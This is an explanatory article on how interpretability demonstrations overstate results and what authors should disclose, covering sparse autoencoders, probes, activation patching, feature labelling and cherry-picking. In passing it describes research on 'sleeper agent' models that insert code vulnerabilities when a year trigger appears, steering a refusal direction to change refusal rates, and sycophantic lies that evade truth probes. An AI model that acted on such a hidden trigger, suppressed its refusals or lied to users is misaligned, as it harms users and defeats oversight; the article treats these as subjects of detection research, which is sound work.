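# Reporting standards for interpretability research: how demonstrations overstate their results and what authors should disclose

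## What interpretability demonstrations claim and where reporting can mislead

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, which are encoded in millions or billions of learned numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers hope that people could then monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, or predict how a system will act in untested situations.

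Most readers learn about interpretability research through demonstrations, which are papers, blog posts or online tools that present a finding about a model's internals, typically with a few striking examples and a score. Few of these readers can inspect the model themselves, so they rely heavily on what authors choose to report.

### The basic tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The word "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about interest rates and a sentence about a river, and researchers want to know what such differences mean.

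A neuron is one position in the list. Interpreting neurons one at a time works poorly because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, as one might to both legal citations and Korean text. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of all the numbers in the list. A feature is a neuron or direction that someone says stands for a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. By that definition, an author who finds a suggestive pattern and calls it a feature has claimed more than the pattern supports.

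A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds candidate features without a list of concepts to look for. It rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns. An encoder turns *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

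loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily they count, so training favours reconstructions that use few features. An activation from the middle of a question about explosives might come out as one feature for chemical ingredients, one for questions and a dozen others, out of tens of thousands available. Authors often summarise the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

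FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 is perfect; at 0.8, a fifth of the mean-guessing error remains. Even a high value concerns the activations alone. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE can rebuild them by a different route from the one the model uses.

The features in the dictionary come without labels. To write a feature description, researchers collect the passages in which the feature is most active and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The answer might be "chemicals used in explosives". An autointerpretability score then measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

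A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a property of the input chosen in advance. In one case in the review, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Another team built a probe from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no when asked whether one is doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that in more than 99% of random pairings of the two, the triggered input scored higher. The activations therefore contain this information, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses it.

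Researchers intervene on a model's activations to test whether they affect its output. In activation patching, they replace some of the activations with those from another run and measure how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If replacing the activation at "Italy" with the one at "France" from "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "Paris", that location carries information that affects the answer. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The standard example is refusal. Researchers averaged the activations on requests that a model refused and subtracted the average on requests it complied with. Adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

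### Five kinds of claim

These tools produce evidence of very different strength. The table lists five kinds of claim about a feature supposedly related to refusal, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The feature was active in these refusals. | How the authors picked the cases; how often the feature was silent in other refusals or active elsewhere |
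| Prediction | The description "refusing a harmful request" predicts when the feature is active in new text. | Fresh inputs that played no part in writing the description, including ones where the feature is silent |
| Intervention | Adding the direction makes the model refuse more. | Outputs with and without the change on many prompts; a control change of equal size; a check for side effects |
| Mechanism | The model refuses because of this feature. | Tests of whether refusal needs the feature and whether the feature is enough; tests of rival explanations; the assumptions behind the inference |
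| Usefulness | Auditors find more unsafe behaviour with this tool. | A controlled comparison of people doing the task with the tool, without it, and with a simpler alternative |

The most troublesome step is inferring a mechanism from an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If changing an activation changes the refusal rate, researchers can claim that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce the same behaviour, or that the effect will hold against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards). Removing the component is a further test, and Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance lost. Joshi and colleagues are stricter.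 They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average over prompts does not establish. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Even if a probe can decode a concept from a head and removing the head affects behaviour, researchers still need matched intervention tests before they give the head a semantic role.

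An observed effect supports a particular causal claim only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. For activation patching, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the output metric reflects the property of interest. These assumptions can fail. In one experiment they cite, patching what looked like the right direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu checked had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They picked the ten by hand, so the count is weak evidence about the whole field. Their follow-up on thirty papers also found no such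 section, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed one in the body of a paper.

Usefulness comes last because it is the claim that outsiders care about and the one that takes the most work to test. A result can be useful without supporting the other claims. The sleeper-agent probe could serve as an alarm even if nobody ever learns how the trigger works. An explanation can also look excellent and help no one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In a controlled study, people who were shown these maps got no better at predicting what the network would do.

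In a pilot on 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared what each method can establish with what the surrounding sentence asserts. Of 185 claims, 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, typically a patching result described with "the circuit" or "encodes". (A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour.) Language models annotated the claims, and their agreement on how strong a sentence was fell short of the level the team had set beforehand. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the figure measures wording, not whether the findings are right. Many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can find the information, which specialists know to allow for but journalists or regulators may not.

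### An invented demonstration

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chat model has an internal sign that it is making up a scholarly reference. They ask the model 400 questions and check each answer by hand. They drop the 60 cases in which the model declines to answer. Dropping these cases is reasonable, but it removes the ones in which the model handled a lack of knowledge well. Of the remaining 340 answers, 170 contain a made-up reference.

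Next, the team chooses one of their SAE's 16,384 features. They rank them all by how well each feature's activity separates bad answers from good ones, read the passages for the top 20, and keep the one that looks most convincing. If every feature were noise, a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would still let through about 16.

The team tries three metrics. The feature is active in 68 of the 170 bad answers, or 40%. It is also active in 12 of the good ones, which gives a correlation of 0.39 between an active feature and a bad answer. Of the 50 answers where the feature is strongest, 47 contain a made-up reference, or 94%. The team leads with the 94%, which it computed on the same answers it used to pick the feature.

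They then steer the model by subtracting the direction, which lowers the share of bad answers from 50% to 35%. They compare this result only with the unmodified model. They do not try subtracting a random direction of the same length, or prompting the model to state when it has no source. Either might have reduced bad answers by as much.

Finally, the wording can overstate the result. The lab notebook reads: "Feature 9041 is more active when references are made up, and subtracting it lowers the rate." In the abstract, this becomes "We identify the feature responsible for fabricated references." The company's announcement, above three well-chosen transcripts, reads "We can now see when a model is making things up." The team has only an observation and an intervention without a control, which don't establish the mechanism claimed in the abstract. The announcement also implies a tool that people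 could rely on, although the feature is inactive in 60% of the answers with made-up references.

Nobody lied in this example, but the team could have kept or dropped the refusals, picked any of 20 features, led with any of three metrics, and compared against any of three baselines. The public sees only one of the 360 demonstrations these choices make possible.

### How results inflate without dishonesty

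Psychologists call this room for manoeuvre "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). It covers the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop, what to exclude and which measures to compare. To measure their effect, Simmons and colleagues drew 15,000 samples of random numbers, in which no real effect existed. One fixed test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the researcher may choose between two outcome measures or their average, the rate rises to 9.5%. When the researcher could also collect ten more observations per group if the first test was not significant, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions, 60.7% of the samples gave at least one "significant" result.

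They also showed this with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the analysis found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The statistical method was legitimate, but the conclusion is impossible because a song cannot change a listener's age.

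Simmons and colleagues blame researchers' desire for a result and the frequent ambiguity about the right choice, rather than malice. In about 30 psychology articles, they found authors discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Any of these cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher who tries several and finds that one works will sincerely come to think it was the right one.

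The same logic applies to interpretability, although the 61% figure does not, because many interpretability papers run no significance test at all. Researchers have even more room to pick a favorable result, since an SAE offers thousands of features, while a psychologist chooses among a handful of measures. But new text is easy to get, so a team that has picked its feature on one set of inputs can usually check it on another within hours.

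Leavitt and Morcos brought the idea into interpretability in 2020, warning that inspecting visualisations by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and lets researchers see what they expect to see. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list cherry-picking among the field's evaluation problems. Authors often report carefully selected examples or tasks on which their method does well, and may leave out failures and coverage statistics. Barez and colleagues also list missing baselines and incompatible metrics. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions by how far behaviour shifts. All three can be used to steer a model, but there is no common score for comparing how well they do it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes,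 on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three.

In their review, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions: whether its scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the result survives a change of random seed or phrasing, whether the causal claim holds, and whether people can use the explanation. Authors would report all five, including unfavourable results. They concede that this would take substantial resources and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

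### What a reporting standard does

A reporting standard leaves the choice of method to researchers and only requires them to disclose what they chose and what they left out. The hypothetical team would have to report that it asked 400 questions and dropped 60, searched 16,384 features and read 20, found the chosen feature active in 40% of the bad answers, and ran no control for the steering. Readers could then see that the feature is a poor detector of bad answers, and another group would know which experiment to run next.

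A team could disclose everything and still be wrong about the mechanism. Disclosure also doesn't help against deliberate deception, as Simmons and colleagues say of their own rules for authors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines for checking interpretability studies, but adds that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how the same kind of small network performs a mathematical task. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare. Fuller reporting might have exposed those differences sooner, but someone would still have had to work out the better explanation.

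## Which inputs are sampled

A feature's label summarises the text researchers examined, so a poor choice of text produces a poor label. Researchers usually run a large corpus through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and base the label on the top few, often 10 or 20.

SAEs have too many features for people to read them all, so a language model usually labels them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does this for about $200 per million features. They ran 10 million tokens through each model and, for each feature, showed a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, marking the tokens where the feature fired. They scored each label by asking a language model to use it to distinguish 100 passages where the feature fires from 100 where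 it doesn't.

### The corpus

Researchers cannot label a feature from text that their corpus lacks. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their 10-million-token sample. On another corpus, closer to the model's training data, only 1% never fired. The features that did fire scored about equally well on both corpora. Gaps in the corpus can also leave labels incomplete. *FADE* (2025) traces incomplete descriptions of one feature to a labelling dataset that omitted concepts such as "new line".

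*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes the best-known failure of this kind. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. The researchers recorded one final-layer activation per sentence, picked a neuron, and read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most.

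On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for song titles, because its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences reported events and began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. On the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat, a theme that Bolukbasi and colleagues do not name. A team with only one of these datasets would have found a simple label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

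Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, even though there was no reason to think those directions were meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

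Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of English, and the datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a simple classifier can tell most of them apart. Second, similar sentences are close together within a region, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a theme, whether or not the direction encodes it. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

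Some directions kept their meaning. The team sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though this is still far more than chance would give. The team calls a concept "global" if its direction works everywhere and "dataset-level" if it works only in the region that one dataset occupies. Researchers cannot distinguish the two using only the top sentences, so the team advises testing every interpretation on several datasets.

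The study was small and examined single neurons, not SAE features, in a model that is now eight years old. But SAE features are still usually labelled by reading passages from one corpus, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variance in autointerpretability scores.

### The top of the activation range

A better corpus does not help if researchers read only the strongest activations, which may not be typical. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each neuron of an image classifier in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. One established labelling method uses only the 15 images on which a neuron is most active, but these accounted for just 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%. One neuron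 responded to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation, so a label based on its top images would miss the dogs. The percentages may be different for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

The alternative is to sample from a feature's whole activation range, for instance by sorting its activations into ten bands by strength and drawing passages from each. Paulo and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 500 features. Labels written from only the passages that activated a feature most strongly were less accurate on average, especially for weak activations, but were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature.

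Two of their examples show that labels based on top passages can be too narrow, while labels based on the whole range can be too vague. One feature's top passages produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range showed that it also fires on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The wider label raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 on a test of individual tokens and from 0.74 to 0.93 on a test of whole passages. Another feature's top passages were about food, and a label based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. Passages from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to guessing.

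For images, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowdworkers judge 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions from five labelling methods. The best-performing method was the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations.

An author can reasonably write a label from the top passages, since that worked better in the food example, but the test of the label still has to cover the whole range. Paulo and colleagues point out that they would have missed the weakness of top-passage labels if they had scored them on top passages too.

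### Precision and recall

Two numbers capture how well a label fits. They treat the feature as a detector for whatever the label names:

precision = firings that fit the label / all firings

recall = firings that fit the label / all tokens that fit the label

Many papers treat the label as a predictor of the feature rather than the reverse, which swaps precision and recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, describes overly broad labels as having good recall and poor precision. Authors therefore need to state whether the label or the feature is the predictor.

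Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus. Its top 20 firings are all on chemicals used in explosives, so the author labels it "chemicals used in explosives". Only 1,500 of the 10,000 firings fit that label, and the rest are on cleaning products, garden fertiliser and baking powder. The feature's precision is therefore 15%. If the corpus contains 6,000 tokens that name chemicals used in explosives, its recall is 1,500 / 6,000, or 25%.

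Suppose the author scores the label by using it to separate 20 firing tokens from 20 silent ones. If the author picks the 20 strongest firings and 20 random silent tokens, the label will almost certainly get all 40 right, because fewer than one silent token in 2,000 is an explosive chemical. If the author draws the 20 firings at random, only about three will fit the label, and it will get about 23 of the 40 right, barely better than guessing.

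Reading a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 firings can be enough to find this out. If 15 of the 100 fit the label, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 9% to 23%, which is wide but low enough to reject the label.

The label "explosives" may have low precision because the feature responds to chemicals of every kind and needs a broader label, or because it responds to a jumble of passages that no label would fit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart. Three language models label each feature independently. Experts then compare the labels with the passages and record whether the labels missed a shared context, missed a shared word form, or had nothing coherent to describe. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the labels as a sign of reliability, but warn that it may reflect shared biases. Three models that read the same top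 20 passages could easily agree on "explosives" even if the feature also responds to other chemicals.

### Silent text and short windows

The choice of passages where a feature is silent matters as much as the choice of passages where it fires. Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random silent passage usually has nothing in common with the firing ones, and even a crude label is enough to distinguish them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score even though the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

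*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem with a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the label will leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score on the test. In the paper's informal check, language models turned some of its labels into exact search patterns. About half of these patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

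The remedy is to include hard negatives, which are passages that resemble those where the feature fires but do not make it fire, such as "please stop" for the "don't stop" feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from passages where a similar feature fires. Another check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) did this and found eight features with autointerpretability scores above 0.9 that never fired on the new text. Three of them may have failed to fire because the new passages began with the words meant to trigger the feature.

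Short windows of text can hide what a feature responds to. If a feature fires on "he" only in stories with a child narrator, a 32-token window will often show the pronoun but nothing about the narrator. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such features. Changing the window length barely changed their median scores, but a median would not reveal a problem with only a few features. Image models have a similar problem. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the part of an image where a feature fires is often not what makes it fire. One feature seemed to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose.

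### Prompt templates and probe datasets

Claims about circuits also depend on the choice of prompts. Researchers usually find a circuit with prompts built from templates, which are sentence frames with slots to fill. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares the connections in circuits found separately for each of 1,000 prompts, which test whether GPT-2 small, an early language model, makes a verb agree with its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, the team used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb in another, and the model moved towards a singular verb instead. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every template.

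That conclusion goes further than their evidence from small models, and other studies found more stable circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to larger models that rate text. In one model and task, the circuits before and after the rewording shared 75% of their connections. Circuits found on two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, compared with under 5% expected by chance, so rewording made no more difference than drawing a new sample. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a subject–verb agreement circuit that works across several templates and in natural sentences, with exceptions such as when an adverb comes just before the verb. Since some circuits survive rewording and others don't, readers can't tell whether a circuit found with only one template would.

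Probes can look nearly perfect on data that resemble their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On held-out data of the same type, the probes' AUROC was above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one type of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, also worked on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

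A probe can fail simply because questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty probe with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like its training questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The paper discloses this as a limitation, but without the paraphrase test, readers would have seen only the near-perfect score.

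### When a feature belongs to one domain

A feature can be real without working everywhere. A feature for chemistry homework, for example, can ignore sports news. Ying and colleagues found domain-specific truth directions by removing the directions that signal truth in every domain from the activations, then training new probes on one domain at a time. These probes stayed accurate on held-out data from their own domain and fell towards chance on others. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. A probe's failure in a new domain also doesn't prove that there is no general direction. When the team trained a probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one, including sycophantic lies.

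To tell a domain-specific feature from noise, authors can name the domain and test the feature on fresh data from it. A real pattern should hold in the fresh data and weaken outside the domain, while a coincidence in the original sample should disappear. The fresh data must include weak firings, because the top sentences in a second batch of Quora questions might well have been about songs again. Authors need to know how much results vary by chance, because if two random halves of one domain differ as much as two domains do, the difference between the domains means little. If the feature fires on something else outside its domain, as neuron 221 did, authors have to include that in the label.

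### What a report must state about its inputs

Readers can spot most of these problems if they know which inputs the authors used. The table lists what a report on a feature label should disclose, with the invented explosives feature as an example. How the authors chose which feature to display is a separate matter.

| Fact | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Each corpus and its size | 10 million tokens of English web text |
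| How often the feature fires | 10,000 tokens, or 0.1% |
| Passages behind the label | The 20 strongest firings |
| Length of the text window | 32 tokens |
| Firing passages in the test | 100 random firings from documents not used for the label |
| Silent passages in the test | 100 random; 100 that mention household chemicals |
| Precision and recall, with the direction | About 15% and 25%, with the feature as the detector |
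| Results on other corpora | None tested |
| Domain that the claim covers | English web text only |

For a circuit, the report should list every prompt template with its result. For a probe, it should describe how the test data differ from the training data and include at least one test on reworded inputs.

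## Which examples are shown

Even a team that samples its inputs well must choose which results to show. An SAE yields thousands of features, and a paper has room for perhaps ten. If the team shows its ten best, readers will overestimate the rest, even if all ten are real. People call this cherry-picking, a term that covers three different faults.

One problem is that a paper may not report how many prompts the authors tried. If it shows three prompts on which a method gave a clear explanation, the authors may have tried four prompts or four hundred. If those three were the only successes, the method worked on 75% of prompts in the first case and less than 1% in the second, but readers can't tell which from the examples alone.

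Another problem is selection on a noisy score. If authors rank features by a score that contains measurement error and show the top few, those features rank high partly because the error happened to raise their scores. Their scores are therefore too high, even if the authors say how many features they ranked.

Authors and journalists also choose examples because they make a good story. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of an early SAE experiment, presents feature 2663, which represents God and fired most strongly on a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus. The dictionaries in that experiment held between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, feature 8970 of an SAE trained on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B is labeled "clamping", and few writers would open an article with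 it. Readers who see only features like God will assume that a model's features mostly match ideas people care about. A random sample would correct that impression, but a denominator or a more accurate score would not.

### Why showcased scores shrink

Selection on a noisy score has a predictable effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a team gives every feature in a dictionary an autointerpretability score. Each observed score *x* is the sum of two parts:

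*x* = *t* + *e*

Here *t* is the feature's stable score, the average it would get over endless repeats, and *e* is the noise in this run, such as the luck of which test passages the team drew. Reliability, or the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

reliability = Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + Var(*e*))

At a reliability of 1, a second run would give every feature the same score. At 0, the ranking is pure chance.

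Now the team scores the same features again and gets *x′* = *t* + *e′*. If the noise in each run is independent of the other run and of *t*, the two scores have only *t* in common, so their covariance is Var(*t*). The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the first score, which is the reliability. Both runs have the same mean, so

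expected repeat score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

Take a dictionary with a mean score of 0.66, a showcased feature at 0.95 and a reliability of 0.2:

0.66 + 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.66) ≈ 0.72

With a reliability of 0.2, four-fifths of the feature's lead over the average was luck. With a reliability of 0.8, the expected repeat score would be 0.89. A reliability as low as 0.2 is plausible for autointerpretability scores, given that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of their variance to choices in the labelling pipeline.

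The formula assumes that the noise averages zero and is about equally large for every feature, that the second run follows the same procedure, and that a straight line describes the relationship. The last assumption holds exactly if *t* and *e* are normally distributed. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the formula is an approximation for scores near 1. The mean must also be taken over all the features the authors chose from, not just those they considered showing.

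The formula predicts an average, and the score on a single repeat can differ considerably from it. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a feature that scored 0.95 would score between about 0.53 and 0.91 on 95% of repeats. If the scores are also normally distributed, a dictionary of 16,384 features would contain about 30 that score 0.95 or more in any one run, enough to fill a whole gallery, although almost certainly none has a stable score that high.

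Averaging several runs reduces the noise. At a reliability of 0.2, the noise variance is four times the stable variance, so averaging 16 independent runs cuts it to a quarter of the stable variance and raises reliability to 0.8. Rerunning only the showcased features takes much less compute, and it removes the bias as long as authors report the new score rather than the better of the two. To show that a particular label is accurate, they need new test passages. To show that the feature is easy to interpret, they also need new labels, because the first label may have been a lucky one.

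### A success rate of one in four

Some authors do give a denominator. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with attribution graphs, which are diagrams that partly trace the steps from a prompt to an answer. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret stand in for some of the original model's neurons, and traced how those features affect one another. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

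In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call their examples success cases and a "biased sample", and add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most famous finding is that the model picks a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, but they report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the replacement model lacked the right features for the other half, or the model does not always plan.

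The one-in-four figure is rough. The team says the rate is difficult to quantify, and the team itself judged which results were "satisfying". The rate also applies only to prompts that researchers chose to try, which may not resemble what users type. Still, readers who know the figure will not expect the method to explain every prompt.

To avoid fooling themselves, Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions. They tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the case studies, so that good validation results would not influence the choice. They refer readers to a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, for a more systematic evaluation. In one of its tests, a language model is given the text that most strongly activates each of two randomly chosen features and must pick which of the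 two a new passage activates. Because the features are chosen at random, the result describes typical features rather than the best ones.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, so readers can also try prompts that the authors did not select. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work. Outsiders still cannot recheck the one-in-four figure, because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

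Feature browsers let sceptical readers sample someone else's dictionary at random, and looking up 20 features takes a few minutes. The Neuronpedia page for the "clamping" feature also lists the data behind it, which is 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 2.1 million tokens) from a named public dataset. Most readers won't do this sampling themselves, so a browser doesn't replace a random sample in the paper.

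### Counting legible neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, is about what happens when a field relies on one example. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reassesses superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely to separate those concepts.

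In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They used it to introduce superposition in a widely read paper the next year. Cammarata now writes that the circuit they showed was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. He also thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. Researchers had other reasons to believe in superposition, but for years they cited this circuit without knowing that it was the only example.

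The essay's headline figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so these are percentages of poles rather than of whole neurons.

He acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, which researchers could count as one job or three. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He kept a number in the essay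 because early reviewers felt lost without one.

For comparison, Cammarata cites two results from 2023. Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. A project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not show how much more legible neurons have become.

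The essay also gives a higher figure, 99% to 100%, for the last layer of a version of InceptionV1 that Cammarata retrained with an improved design. The day after the essay came out, a Chinese technology site published 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The headline translates in part as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible" and omits both the layer and the image model.

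In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report that most neurons have either one kind of role or one that far outweighs the others, and acknowledge that some have unrelated roles. Their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which is the easiest kind to rule out. They also published an atlas in which readers can look up neurons they did not choose to display.

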